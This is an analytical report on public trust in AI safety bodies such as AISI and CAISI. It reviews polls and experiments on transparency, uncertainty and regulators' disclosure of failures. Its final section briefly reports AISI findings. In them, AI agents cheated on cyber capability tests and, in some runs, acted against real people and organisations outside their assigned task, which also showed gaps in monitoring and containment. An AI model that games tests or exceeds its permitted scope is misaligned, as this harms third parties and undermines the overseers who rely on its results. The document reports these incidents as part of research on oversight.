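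*Public Opinion*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The share was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, and the average was 54%. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* gives the same average for 30 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Ipsos among its sources, so the two averages probably come from one survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

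Ipsos also found that 48% of people across its 30 countries trusted that companies using AI would keep their personal data safe, slightly fewer than trusted their governments to regulate AI. The share was lower in Britain, at 37%, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

The newest multi-country study, the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), looks instead at governments' own use of AI. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve each of six outcomes when using AI. It counted scores of 6 or more as confidence. On average across member countries, 35% of people were not confident about any of the six, while 22% were confident about five or all six.

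More people expected government AI to be useful than expected it to be fair or open. Forty-three percent were confident that it would tailor services better and 42% that it would cut costs. Only 35% expected fair treatment, 34% expected agencies to be transparent about how they used AI, and 32% expected them to protect personal data. In the terms used for regulators, people rated governments higher on competence than on integrity. A safety body that publishes its work is trying to improve its reputation for integrity, where people expect least of government AI.

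### Why countries differ

Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries they studied, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In 19 countries, such trust was also higher among people who were more excited than concerned about AI, with a gap of 35 points in Greece. Ipsos found that the countries where people were most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where people most expected it to help their country's economy.

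People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI depends heavily on their general view of that power. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted it to do so, compared with 15% on the left. Few of these respondents can have known American AI policy well enough for that to explain the gaps. They seem to have answered from their overall impression of the country, much as Dutch respondents rated their regulators from a general impression.

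Those impressions can change quickly. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026), based on interviews from February to May 2026, found that opinion of the two countries had reversed in many places. The United States' ten-point lead over China on regulating AI dates from a year earlier, so it may have shrunk or disappeared.

The OECD found that individuals who trusted public institutions tended to be more hopeful about government AI, but countries with high trust were not consistently more hopeful. More than 40% of people had low confidence in their government's use of AI in Norway, which usually ranks high for trust in government, and the same was true in Estonia, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Korea and Switzerland had notably more optimists. Something other than trust may explain these differences between countries, and the OECD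 suggests experience with digital public services and cultural attitudes to technology.

Individuals' confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately predicted their optimism about government AI far better than any other answer the OECD examined. This fits the idea that trust in oversight leads to trust in AI, but people gave both answers in the same questionnaire. Someone with a positive view of government would tend to score high on both, even if neither view had caused the other.

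None of these surveys compares trust with how well each country regulates AI, so they don't show whether India's 89% is too high or Greece's 22% too low.

### Changes over time

Pollsters measure change most reliably when they repeat a question with the same kind of sample, as Quinnipiac, Gallup and Ipsos have all done.

| Question | Pollster and country | Earlier results | 2026 results |
|---|---|---|---|
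| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac, US | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| AI will do more good than harm in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac, US | 38% (April 2025) | 34% (March), 34% (September) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup, US | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup, US | 31% (2025) | 27% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos, Britain | 46% (2023) | 38% |

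Gallup finds fewer pessimists than Quinnipiac partly because it lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% of Americans chose in 2026. In both polls, American opinion of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026. The decline is less clear over a longer period, because the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good only returned to its 2023 level in 2026, and trust in businesses remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

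Young Americans' attitudes changed most. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. This generation uses AI a lot, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the change. Across all ages, the share of Americans who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, yet attitudes worsened. The OECD found that people who know more about AI expect more good from government use of it, but that difference between people at one moment does not predict how attitudes will change as everyone learns more.

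In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell by four points, and the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%. Many undecided people seem to have come to expect more harm, but Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so it could not track how individuals' views changed.

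Opinion then hardly moved between March and September 2026, despite a run of publicised incidents with AI agents. The two-point dip in the share expecting harm is well within sampling error, since two polls the size of the March one would have to differ by nearly five points before chance became an unlikely explanation. People who are easily alarmed by AI may have decided against it before the incidents. The totals would also look the same if the incidents turned some people against AI while useful experiences won over a similar number.

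Polls like these show levels of trust and sometimes trends, but they cannot show what caused either. Research on attitudes to AI more generally has the same weakness. Of the 251 studies reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% used survey experiments. The reviewers found that the word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers focused on it. They warn that people's trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself.

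### Trust in safety bodies

The poll questions described above are about AI itself, companies and their leaders, political parties, the president, Congress and whole governments, and none mentions AISI or CAISI. Someone who distrusts Congress might still trust government scientists to run a test and report the result, while someone else might see CAISI as just another part of the Trump administration. General polls don't measure how many people hold either view.

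Pollsters asking about AISI would first have to find out whether people had heard of it and knew what it did. Separate questions about competence, benevolence and honesty would then show whether people doubted the institute's skill or its motives. If pollsters asked the same people those questions before and after AISI published a major report, and also asked a comparison group that had not seen it, they could see whose trust the report had changed and in which direction.

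## Does openness raise trust in the regulator?

People who read about a regulator's decision tend to trust the regulator a little more afterwards. But some experiments on government openness find no change in trust, and a few find that it falls. These experiments concern inspectorates, health services, local councils and political parties, not AI safety bodies.

### The Dutch experiment

The Dutch experiment on the financial, health care and education regulators is the closest match to a safety body that explains its own work. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues had about 100 people read each of the five versions of the text for each regulator. A market research company recruited the 1,546 adults from large panels so that they matched the population fairly well in sex, age and education. The invitations did not mention the topic, so people with a special interest in regulators had no extra reason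 to take part.

Everyone outside the control groups read about a lender, a nursing home or a school that broke the rules, got a second chance and received a sanction a year later. The regulator first held back a penalty because it could cause the offender financial trouble and hurt the people who depended on it. Accounts of the process mentioned steps such as hearings, and the main reason given for the sanction was protecting vulnerable customers, clients or pupils.

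The researchers compared the groups using the F statistic, which compares the differences between the groups' average scores with the differences among people within each group. F is usually close to 1 if the texts have no effect. For the three regulators together, it was 7.91, and a value that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The effect was still small, as what people read accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust (partial eta squared = 0.020).

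When the researchers compared the control group with all the other readers, F was 30.39. If the five groups were equal in size, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average). The average reader of a decision would then trust the regulator more than about 64% of the control group did, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

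The results differed between regulators. The last column of the table follows from the published F values.

| Dutch regulator | F | Probability of such a result by chance | Share of variation in trust due to the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate of Education | 6.02 | less than 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Health Care Inspectorate | 4.19 | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Authority for the Financial Markets | 1.70 | 14.3% | 1.3% |

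With five groups and about 500 people, chance alone would produce a share of about 0.8% on average, so the financial regulator's 1.3% is hard to distinguish from chance. This doesn't prove that openness fails in finance, because the groups who read about the financial regulator's decision still trusted it somewhat more than the control group did. The test of whether the effect differed between the three regulators also only just passed the usual threshold, with a probability of 4.6% against a required maximum of 5%. A second experiment could easily find a small effect for the financial regulator too.

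The researchers had expected reasons to work better than other kinds of openness, but across the three regulators they did not. Only the education inspectorate gained more trust from readers who learned the reasons than from readers of the other versions. These readers had also been less willing to accept the sanction, a heavy fine that would leave the school with less money for its pupils, and they rated the decision as more difficult than the other two. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that people examine reasons when they doubt a decision and skip over them when punishing the offender seems obviously right.

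That explanation came after the results, and it is based on only one of the three regulators. If reasons never made any difference, at least one of the three would still show a result this strong nearly 5% of the time.

### Openness or good news

The control group in the Dutch experiment read nothing about the case. The regulator had been open with the other readers, but they had also learned something to its credit, that it had caught an offender, shown some mercy, come back a year later as promised and punished the offence. They might have trusted the regulator just as much if they had heard the same story from someone else.

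The experiment cannot establish whether openness or the good news itself raised trust, but one result suggests it was the good news. Readers who learned only of the decision trusted the regulators about as much as those who also learned how and why the regulators had made it. If openness itself had raised trust, more openness should probably have raised it further. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same story and adding that the regulator had kept the case secret until a journalist discovered it.

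The three regulators also paid for the data collection, and three of the six authors worked for them. This is a reason for others to repeat the experiment, although the published result for the financial regulator was not one a sponsor would have wanted.

### The average across studies

The meta-analysis *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust* (Wang and Guan, 2023) pooled 436 effect sizes from 49 studies of transparency and trust in government. The average effect was positive and statistically significant, at 0.13.

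Their abstract gives the unit only as "points". Meta-analyses normally express effects either as correlations or in standard deviations, and the two would mean different things here:

- If 0.13 is a correlation, transparency accounts for about 1.7% of the variation in trust (0.13 × 0.13 = 0.0169).
- If it is a difference of 0.13 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, transparency accounts for about 0.4%.

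The effect is small in both cases, and smaller than the 0.35 standard deviations in the Dutch experiment. The 436 effect sizes are also weaker evidence than 436 independent results would be, because each study supplied about nine on average and results from the same respondents are not independent.

*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust* found that openness had a weaker effect on trust when governments released information through computers and when the information concerned decision-making. AISI and CAISI publish online, and explaining their choices would be decision transparency, so both results are reasons to expect a smaller effect than the average. The effect also varied with how much governments disclosed and with the information's "colour", meaning how favourably it reflects on the government. Neither relationship was linear, so publishing twice as much would not necessarily double the gain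 in trust.

Trust may also be one of the harder things to achieve through openness. Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed 187 studies and concluded that transparency had a better record of increasing public participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption than of raising trust. Openness may therefore make a public body more trustworthy without the public noticing.

### Why surveys find more than experiments

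In many surveys, people who rate their government as more open also say they trust it more. A person's general view of government can influence both answers, as in the OECD's survey on government AI. Researchers call the resulting distortion common-source bias.

A person's general outlook can create a large false link between their answers on openness and trust. Suppose outlook has a correlation of 0.5 with each answer. Even if openness has no effect on trust, the two answers will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is nearly twice the average in the meta-analysis, if that average is a correlation.

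Of the 46 studies in Ripamonti's review, 20 took both measurements from the same source, and only one of those 20 took steps to deal with the resulting bias. Ripamonti set the other 19 aside. Ninety percent of those 19 had found that transparency raised trust, and none had found that it lowered trust. The results of the remaining 27 studies were much less favorable.

| Effect of transparency on trust | Studies comparing people or places at one moment | Experiments |
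|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 |
| Negative | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1 | 2 |

Without the unreliable surveys, the results of surveys and experiments are almost identical. Surveys seem to find a larger effect than experiments mainly because so many of them ask the same people about both openness and trust. If the 49 studies in Wang and Guan's meta-analysis include such surveys, their average effect is probably too high.

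Using separate sources doesn't establish whether openness affects trust or trust affects openness. Ripamonti describes a comparison of countries in which governments with more open budgets were less trusted, and a Chinese study in which courts that published more of their decisions were less trusted. Openness may have lowered trust in both cases. But a distrusted government may also publish more of its budget to regain trust, while a trusted court may see less need to publish its decisions. Only an experiment can rule out this second explanation.

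Counting studies gives a trivial positive result the same weight as a large negative one, but it does show that negative findings are too common to dismiss as exceptions.

### Reasons, minutes and life-and-death decisions

The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has produced some of the best-known negative results. DemocracySpot's *Does transparency lead to trust* (2013) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which citizens read about officials making a hard choice over which of two groups to prioritize in public health care. According to Ripamonti, people who learned how the officials had decided trusted the health service less.

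One explanation is that people dislike watching officials trade one person's health against another's, even though they know someone has to do it. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) tested whether the subject of the decision was responsible. The 1,032 participants saw decisions about either culture and leisure or traffic safety, where lives are at stake less directly than in health care. Whether openness made people more willing to accept a decision depended on the policy area, but Ripamonti notes that openness had no significant effect on trust in either area.

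People can accept a decision without trusting the body that made it. A driver may accept a lower speed limit after reading the reasons for it and still think the road authority is incompetent. Several of the more encouraging results in this research concern acceptance, so they provide little evidence about trust.

Another Swedish experiment compared giving reasons with full openness, using a story about a school that was adopting new rules of conduct. Some people read the reasons for the rules, while others learned about the discussions that led to them. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that decision-makers could gain as much acceptance by deciding behind closed doors and carefully explaining the decision afterwards as through "fishbowl transparency", where everyone can watch. Letting people watch gained more acceptance only if the discussion was close to ideal, with respectful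 people exchanging rational arguments. Real meetings often fall short of that. In a Dutch experiment that Ripamonti describes, people who read literal transcripts of a local council's debates trusted the council less.

In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box*, de Fine Licht similarly concluded from five experiments that giving people mainly the justification for a decision can work as well as more demanding forms of openness, or better. This is useful for a safety body that has to keep some of its work secret. It could explain why it tested one model before another without publishing its staff's debate about the choice. But a justification written afterwards can hide the real reason, and outsiders who never see the discussion cannot tell whether it does.

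The Swedish and Dutch results conflict on contested decisions. In Sweden, openness did worst when the stakes were highest, while in the Netherlands giving reasons helped most with the decision people found hardest. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that the public dislikes watching politicians bargain but is more forgiving of bodies at some distance from politics. The reasons also differed in content. Readers learned that the inspectorate fined the school to protect pupils, but that the health service's decision to favour one group meant another would have to wait or go without.

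A safety body could be in either position. It might explain that it warned a company about a model because the safeguards were weak, in which case its reason would be to protect people. But if it explained how large a risk of mass casualties it would tolerate in return for a useful product, readers might react as the Swedish readers did to health care.

### Rights to information and rules about money

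A safety body might avoid these reactions if people valued the right to see its information more than the information itself. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two experiments on this idea with American adults. In the first, people who read about the Freedom of Information Act trusted government slightly less than both a control group and a group that read a placebo text. In the second, one group read about the government's open data website, and two groups read differently worded descriptions of the Act. Trust in these three groups did not differ significantly from trust in the control group.

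Trust may not have risen because a law entitling people to demand documents implies that officials would otherwise keep them hidden. Whatever the reason, a safety body can't assume that promising to be open will reassure people who never read its reports.

Rules that force politicians to disclose specific information have done better. *The effects of transparency regulation on political trust and perceived corruption* (Crepaz and Arikan, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,373 people in Ireland. Transparency about political donations raised trust in parties. Requiring members of parliament to declare their assets, which helps expose conflicts of interest, made people see them as less corrupt. Transparency about lobbying did not change attitudes to business interest groups.

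Lobbying rules may have failed because people did not know how to interpret them. *Lobbying transparency and attitudes towards interest groups* (Crepaz, 2024) describes a related Irish experiment in which 569 people saw either neutral information or a replica of a public lobbying register, with more or less detail. The register neither raised nor lowered trust in businesses or campaigning organisations, and it did not change how corrupt people thought they were. The more detailed version did no better. Crepaz concluded from participants' reactions that many had little interest in lobbying or little understanding of it. Crepaz had kept the register's content as neutral as possible, so the experiment does not show how people would react to evidence of improper lobbying.

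Disclosures of politicians' donations and assets are easier to understand than a register of meetings, and they address a suspicion many people already have, that politicians can be bought. By analogy, a safety body might gain more trust by stating plainly whether its staff own shares in AI companies than by publishing more test results. Nobody has tested this, and the analogy may not hold because politicians start with less trust than most regulators.

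### Readers differ

The average effect of openness can hide opposite reactions. *Transparency and Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2016) describes an experiment in which 570 people saw one of three versions of a Dutch government website. A control group saw general information. The second group saw outdated, hard-to-understand information about the results of government policy, and the third saw timely, clear information. All the information was fairly positive.

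Neither version of the website affected people who said they knew a lot about the subject. Among those who knew little, the poor website made the government seem less competent. The good website made it seem more benevolent, but only to people who knew little and already had little trust in government. There was no such gain across the whole sample. Results for small subgroups are less reliable than results for everyone, because researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by luck.

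By contrast, Ripamonti reports that in an Irish experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic, detailed information about the government's handling of the pandemic raised trust among people who already trusted the government and lowered it among those who did not. One difference is that almost everyone in Ireland had strong views about the pandemic, while few Dutch people would have had strong views about the air pollution policy on the test website. Few people know of AI safety bodies, so public opinion about them is probably closer to the Dutch case today. It could become more like the Irish case if AI becomes a partisan issue.

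Grimmelikhuijsen's dissertation, *Transparency and trust*, draws on three experiments to call transparency a "hygiene factor". The term comes from research on job satisfaction and describes things like decent working conditions, which people resent when they are missing but barely notice when they are there. Openness did not raise trust, but people could lose trust if the government was less open than they expected. The later experiment on regulators did find a gain, so the description does not fit every case. It does fit the poor website, which damaged trust more than general information that disclosed nothing in particular.

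Openness would still be worthwhile for a safety body even if it were only a hygiene factor, meaning that it prevents a loss of trust but doesn't raise trust. A comparison of trust before and after publication would miss this benefit.

### How far a report reaches

Outside an experiment, most people would never see texts like these. Suppose that reading a safety body's report raises a person's trust by 0.3 standard deviations, slightly less than in the Dutch experiment, and that 5% of the public reads it. The average change across the whole public is

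0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 standard deviations.

If half the public trusted the body beforehand, that share would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. Most national polls have a margin of error several times larger. A pollster would need to interview about 70,000 people before the report and another 70,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, so an unchanged poll result cannot show that the report failed to raise its readers' trust.

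Five percent is also a generous estimate, since in Britain it would mean more than two and a half million adults reading a technical report. In Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer's experiment, trust changed only among people who knew little about government. They point out that such people are also the hardest to reach and rarely visit a government website unprompted, and they suggest using social media to draw them in. Ripamonti describes an American example in which people were mailed statements about Social Security, the public pension system. Recipients learned more about the system and became more confident that their pensions would be there when they retired. But a safety body has nothing to send that is as personal as a statement about the reader's own pension.

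News coverage could affect public trust more than a better website would. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of the public reads the report and another 40% hears about it in the news, and that the coverage shifts the second group's trust by only 0.05 standard deviations, up or down.

| Who learns of the report | Change in average trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Readers only | +0.015 |
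| Readers, plus a large audience for favourable news | +0.035 |
| Readers, plus a large audience for unfavourable news | −0.005 |

News coverage affects each person's trust less than the report does, but its total effect is larger because far more people see it. Unfavourable coverage would offset the whole gain in trust among the report's readers.

Outsiders' statements about a body can also matter more than its actual openness. In *Transparency actually*, an experiment with 1,099 people, de Fine Licht varied both the actual openness of a political decision and the cues people received about it, such as statements from external sources. People's impressions of openness depended largely on the cues. Those who thought the process was open considered it fairer and were more willing to accept the decision, but actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance.

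Part of this finding has the same weakness as the surveys. The researcher could assign people to read a cue but not to believe that a process was open, so people with a generally good opinion of politics may have rated everything more highly. The evidence for the effect of the cues themselves is stronger. If a newspaper reports that a safety body "refused to publish" one test, many people may conclude that the body is secretive, even if it has published 30 others. A secretive body with sympathetic press coverage could likewise get a reputation for openness. Specialists who check a body's work could make both errors less likely, but only if journalists consult them.

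### Which regulator does a safety body resemble?

Of the three Dutch regulators, the Authority for the Financial Markets looks most like AISI or CAISI. It oversees private companies in a technical field and deals mostly with professionals. It was also the least known of the three. If these features explain its weak result, a safety body should expect little gain in trust from publishing its decisions.

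Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues offer several explanations for that result, not all of which apply to AI. One is that finance is abstract, so a single decision does little to make the regulator seem closer. The same is probably true of a report on whether a model can help someone write malicious software. Another is that the financial regulator's work has little to do with people's everyday problems. This fits AI less well, because many people use chatbots every week and parents worry about what their children ask them. Readers might react to a report on how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress as people did to the health and education inspectorates.

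A third explanation is that people have less patience with private companies than with schools. They expect a regulator to punish a lender and are less impressed when it does. A safety body faces the same impatience with the companies it tests, but cannot satisfy it because it cannot fine anyone. Every Dutch text ended with a sanction, and readers generally preferred the sanction to the second chance. An accurate account of AISI's work would often end with the institute telling a company about a weakness and leaving it to decide what to do. Openness might make up for the missing powers, but the Dutch experiment gives no reason to assume that a story without a sanction would raise trust as much.

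The comparison is also weak because it covers only three regulators, which differ in many ways at once, including how well people know them. The evidence on that factor is inconsistent. In the website experiment, openness affected only people who knew little, which would suggest large effects for an obscure regulator, yet the most obscure of the three Dutch regulators showed the smallest effect. Most Dutch adults also trusted all three regulators beforehand. An American who distrusts both the government and AI companies might dismiss a flattering account from CAISI, or might be pleasantly surprised by it, as the distrustful visitors to the Dutch website were.

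## What happens to trust when the published news is bad?

Readers in the Dutch experiment learned about regulators that had done their job, but a safety body often has worse news to publish. On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that it had found AI models cheating in all of its tests of cyber capabilities, and two weeks later it disclosed a serious failure in its own testing. The UK government has said that it shares AISI's findings partly to "build trust". Experiments on vaccines, statistics and regulatory failures suggest that bad news can sometimes build trust, depending on what the news is about and how the body reports it.

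### Bad news about a product

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities knew that telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks could put them off getting it. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages about a vaccine with specific ones, either favourable or unfavourable. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

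Specific bad news about the vaccine made people less willing to accept it, but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Acceptance of a product and trust in the authority that assesses it can therefore move in opposite directions. If a safety body warned that a popular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, people might use the chatbot less and trust the body more. That would be good for calibrated trust, but it would differ from the sequence Elizabeth Kelly described, in which safety leads to trust and trust leads to wider use.

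The comparison with vaccines may be too favorable to safety bodies, though. Health authorities wanted people to be vaccinated, so admitting a drawback made their own campaign harder, and readers may have taken the admission as a sign of honesty. A safety body is supposed to look for dangers, so it may get less credit for finding one. It is more likely to seem honest when it reports something embarrassing, such as a mistake in one of its own tests.

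Openness about drawbacks may also do little for people who are already suspicious. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines, who found a message giving both benefits and harms no more trustworthy than one giving only the benefits. Almost 35% did say that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% said that key information was missing, though people are not always right about why they hold an opinion.

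### Admitting uncertainty

A safety body also has to decide how to report results it is unsure of. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment with 1,531 people on the BBC News website.

The first experiment had 1,122 participants, who read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Higher scores in the table mean more trust.

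| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers by 0.28. In the second experiment, the sentence again lowered trust in the number but did not significantly lower trust in the writers.

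People seem to tolerate uncertainty better when someone tells them how large it is, but they don't necessarily take in the size. In the second experiment, people who saw a range twice as wide as the original did not find the number significantly more uncertain than people who saw one half as wide. A safety body that publishes a very wide range may keep its reputation for honesty while readers put too much faith in the figure in the middle.

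A much larger experiment had similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range, from 10% to 34%, slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in those who produced it. Saying only that the figure was uncertain reduced trust in both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, giving a range for projected deaths also had minimal effects on trust. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another Covid-19 study in which people trusted scientists less when a forecast of deaths came as a range.

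These experiments apply to only part of what a safety body has to explain. Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the evidence behind it, and writers usually convey the second kind through a list of caveats. An institute can count how often a model misbehaved in a test and put a range around the result. Most readers would want to know how likely the model is to behave the same way in an office, but it is much harder to put a range around that.

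Expressing more uncertainty can also mislead. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, changed how it communicated about vaccines, and an international team studied the effects. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that even subtle changes in wording can affect how people see vaccines and the authorities. According to the University of Erfurt, participants trusted the CDC less and agreed more with typical patterns of science denial, such as unrealistic demands for proof. Cornelia Betsch, a professor at Erfurt, said communication must match the evidence, especially where scientists already broadly agree.

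In Petersen's experiments, authorities gained trust by being specific about real drawbacks, whereas the CDC lost trust by using vaguer language about a subject with strong evidence. A safety body would also risk losing trust if it hedged a clear finding to avoid offending a company.

### When the regulator has failed

News of a regulator's own failure damages trust in it more directly. In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) tested what a regulator should say in that situation. Between April and June 2022, they showed 1,568 Danish adults news stories in which a regulator had apparently been too lenient. In these stories, pesticides on broccoli had poisoned people, hackers had leaked personal data from an unsecured hospital server, or a bank's faulty computer system had overcharged customers. Some participants instead read about a financial regulator that had been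 too strict. Each participant read stories about two of the three sectors.

In the control group, nobody asked the regulator to comment. Everyone else read one of five responses:

- The regulator did not want to make a statement.
- It admitted the problem but said it had acted within acceptable standards (a justification).
- It admitted the problem but said it had lacked resources (an excuse).
- It admitted responsibility and apologised.
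- It admitted responsibility and said it had assigned more staff to prevent a repeat.

Participants then rated the regulator's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. The table groups the two responses that admitted only the problem into one category and the two that admitted responsibility into another. The last column gives the gap in trust between admitting responsibility and refusing to comment, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

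| Story | Not asked | Refused to comment | Admitted the problem | Admitted responsibility | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, too lenient | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 | 0.34 |
| Data protection, too lenient | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| Finance, too lenient | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| Finance, too strict | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.59 | 0.19 |

Regulators that refused to comment scored lowest in every story. The gap between refusing and admitting responsibility was statistically significant in the three stories about lenient regulators. It was about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly as large as the gap between the control group and the other readers in the Dutch experiment.

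The researchers had expected accepting responsibility to matter most, but it did not do significantly better than admitting only the problem. Among the individual responses, only the justification did significantly better than refusing to comment in the food story, only the plan for future action did in the data protection story, and both did in the finance story about a lenient regulator. The apology and the excuse did not do significantly better than refusing to comment in any of these stories.

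People may want to know that the regulator had a good reason for what it did or that it will now act differently, and an apology offers neither. Aleksovska and colleagues warn against comparing the sectors closely, though, because the stories also differed in how serious the harm was, with poisoning from broccoli being worse than an excessive bank fee.

None of the responses made a significant difference when the financial regulator had been too strict. A safety body could face a similar accusation, such as exaggerating the dangers of AI and delaying useful products. If the Danish result carries over, even a well-written reply would do little to change the minds of people who hear that criticism. The evidence is limited, since only one of the four stories involved a regulator being too strict.

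For a body deciding whether to reveal a mistake that nobody else knows about, the experiment's more important limit is that the news was already out in every version. Trust was higher when the regulator spoke than when it refused to comment, but rarely significantly higher than in the control group, where nobody had asked the regulator for its view. The exception was data protection, where admitting responsibility also led to higher trust than in the control group. The experiment did not measure trust before people read the stories, so it could not show how much each failure had reduced trust.

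A body deciding whether to hide a mistake must consider the chance of being found out. Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosing the mistake would lower trust by 0.1 points, while being caught hiding it would lower trust by 0.5. Hiding it would then be better for trust on average only if the chance of discovery were below 20% (0.1 ÷ 0.5). Experimental evidence also suggests an advantage in disclosing failures first. According to Aleksovska and colleagues, Grimmelikhuijsen and two co-authors found in 2018 that a regulator lost less trust if it announced its failure in a press release before critical news coverage appeared.

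The Danish results also raise an ethical problem, because a justification can increase trust whether or not it is true, and participants could not check whether the regulator had followed acceptable standards. Danes have relatively high trust in government, and Aleksovska and colleagues caution that people in less trusting countries may react differently.

### AISI's own failure

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team discovered that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations, well outside the task they had been given. AISI stopped the related tests and a week later, on 4 August, published its *Incident Report* with a longer technical report.

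AISI told GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, before it told the public. The two organisations also notified the GitHub users the agents had interacted with, and AISI contacted other affected parties. AISI said it had found no resulting real-world harm. It also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, although AISI and METR had not yet agreed on its scope.

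The report combined several of the responses from the Danish experiment. AISI justified its test design by saying that other evaluators commonly worked the same way. It also accepted some responsibility for not reconsidering an old judgement about risk "quickly enough" as models improved. It promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests while they ran, and change how it designed them. It did not apologise, but judging by the Danish experiment, this probably did little damage to trust.

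AISI reported unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, and said that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings. Van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty without numbers, as AISI did here, can reduce trust. But inventing a range would have been worse, because the runs took place under unusual conditions and AISI had no sound basis for extending the 8% to ordinary use.

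Parts of the report also promoted AISI itself. AISI called itself a capable organisation with strong safety practices and described the incident as exactly what it exists to uncover. A sceptical reader could reply that AISI had set out to test the agents' skills, and that its staff found the behaviour through general security monitoring only after the agents had approached real people.

In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI said that it had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident, had since made the three promised changes and could resume most of its testing. It called this the first phase of the work and listed what remained to be done. On 23 October it published an analysis of why the model had behaved as it did. Two months after AISI promised the changes, the public could read its account of what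 it had done, whereas participants in the Danish experiment had only a promise to judge.

### How others described the incident

Most people who heard about the incident would have learned of it from sources other than AISI. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* repeated AISI's statement that the incident called for "scrutiny, transparency, and action". Australia's Country News wrote that the report underscored the "lax state of safeguards" around tests of AI agents. Scientific American noted that recent tests had exposed gaps in how people monitor and contain such agents.

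The software developer Simon Willison (2026) began a post about the report with "It happened again" and described AISI as having accidentally attacked other companies. AISI's failure followed similar incidents at AI companies. Readers may forgive a first failure more easily than one that looks like part of a pattern, a problem that one-off experiments cannot address.

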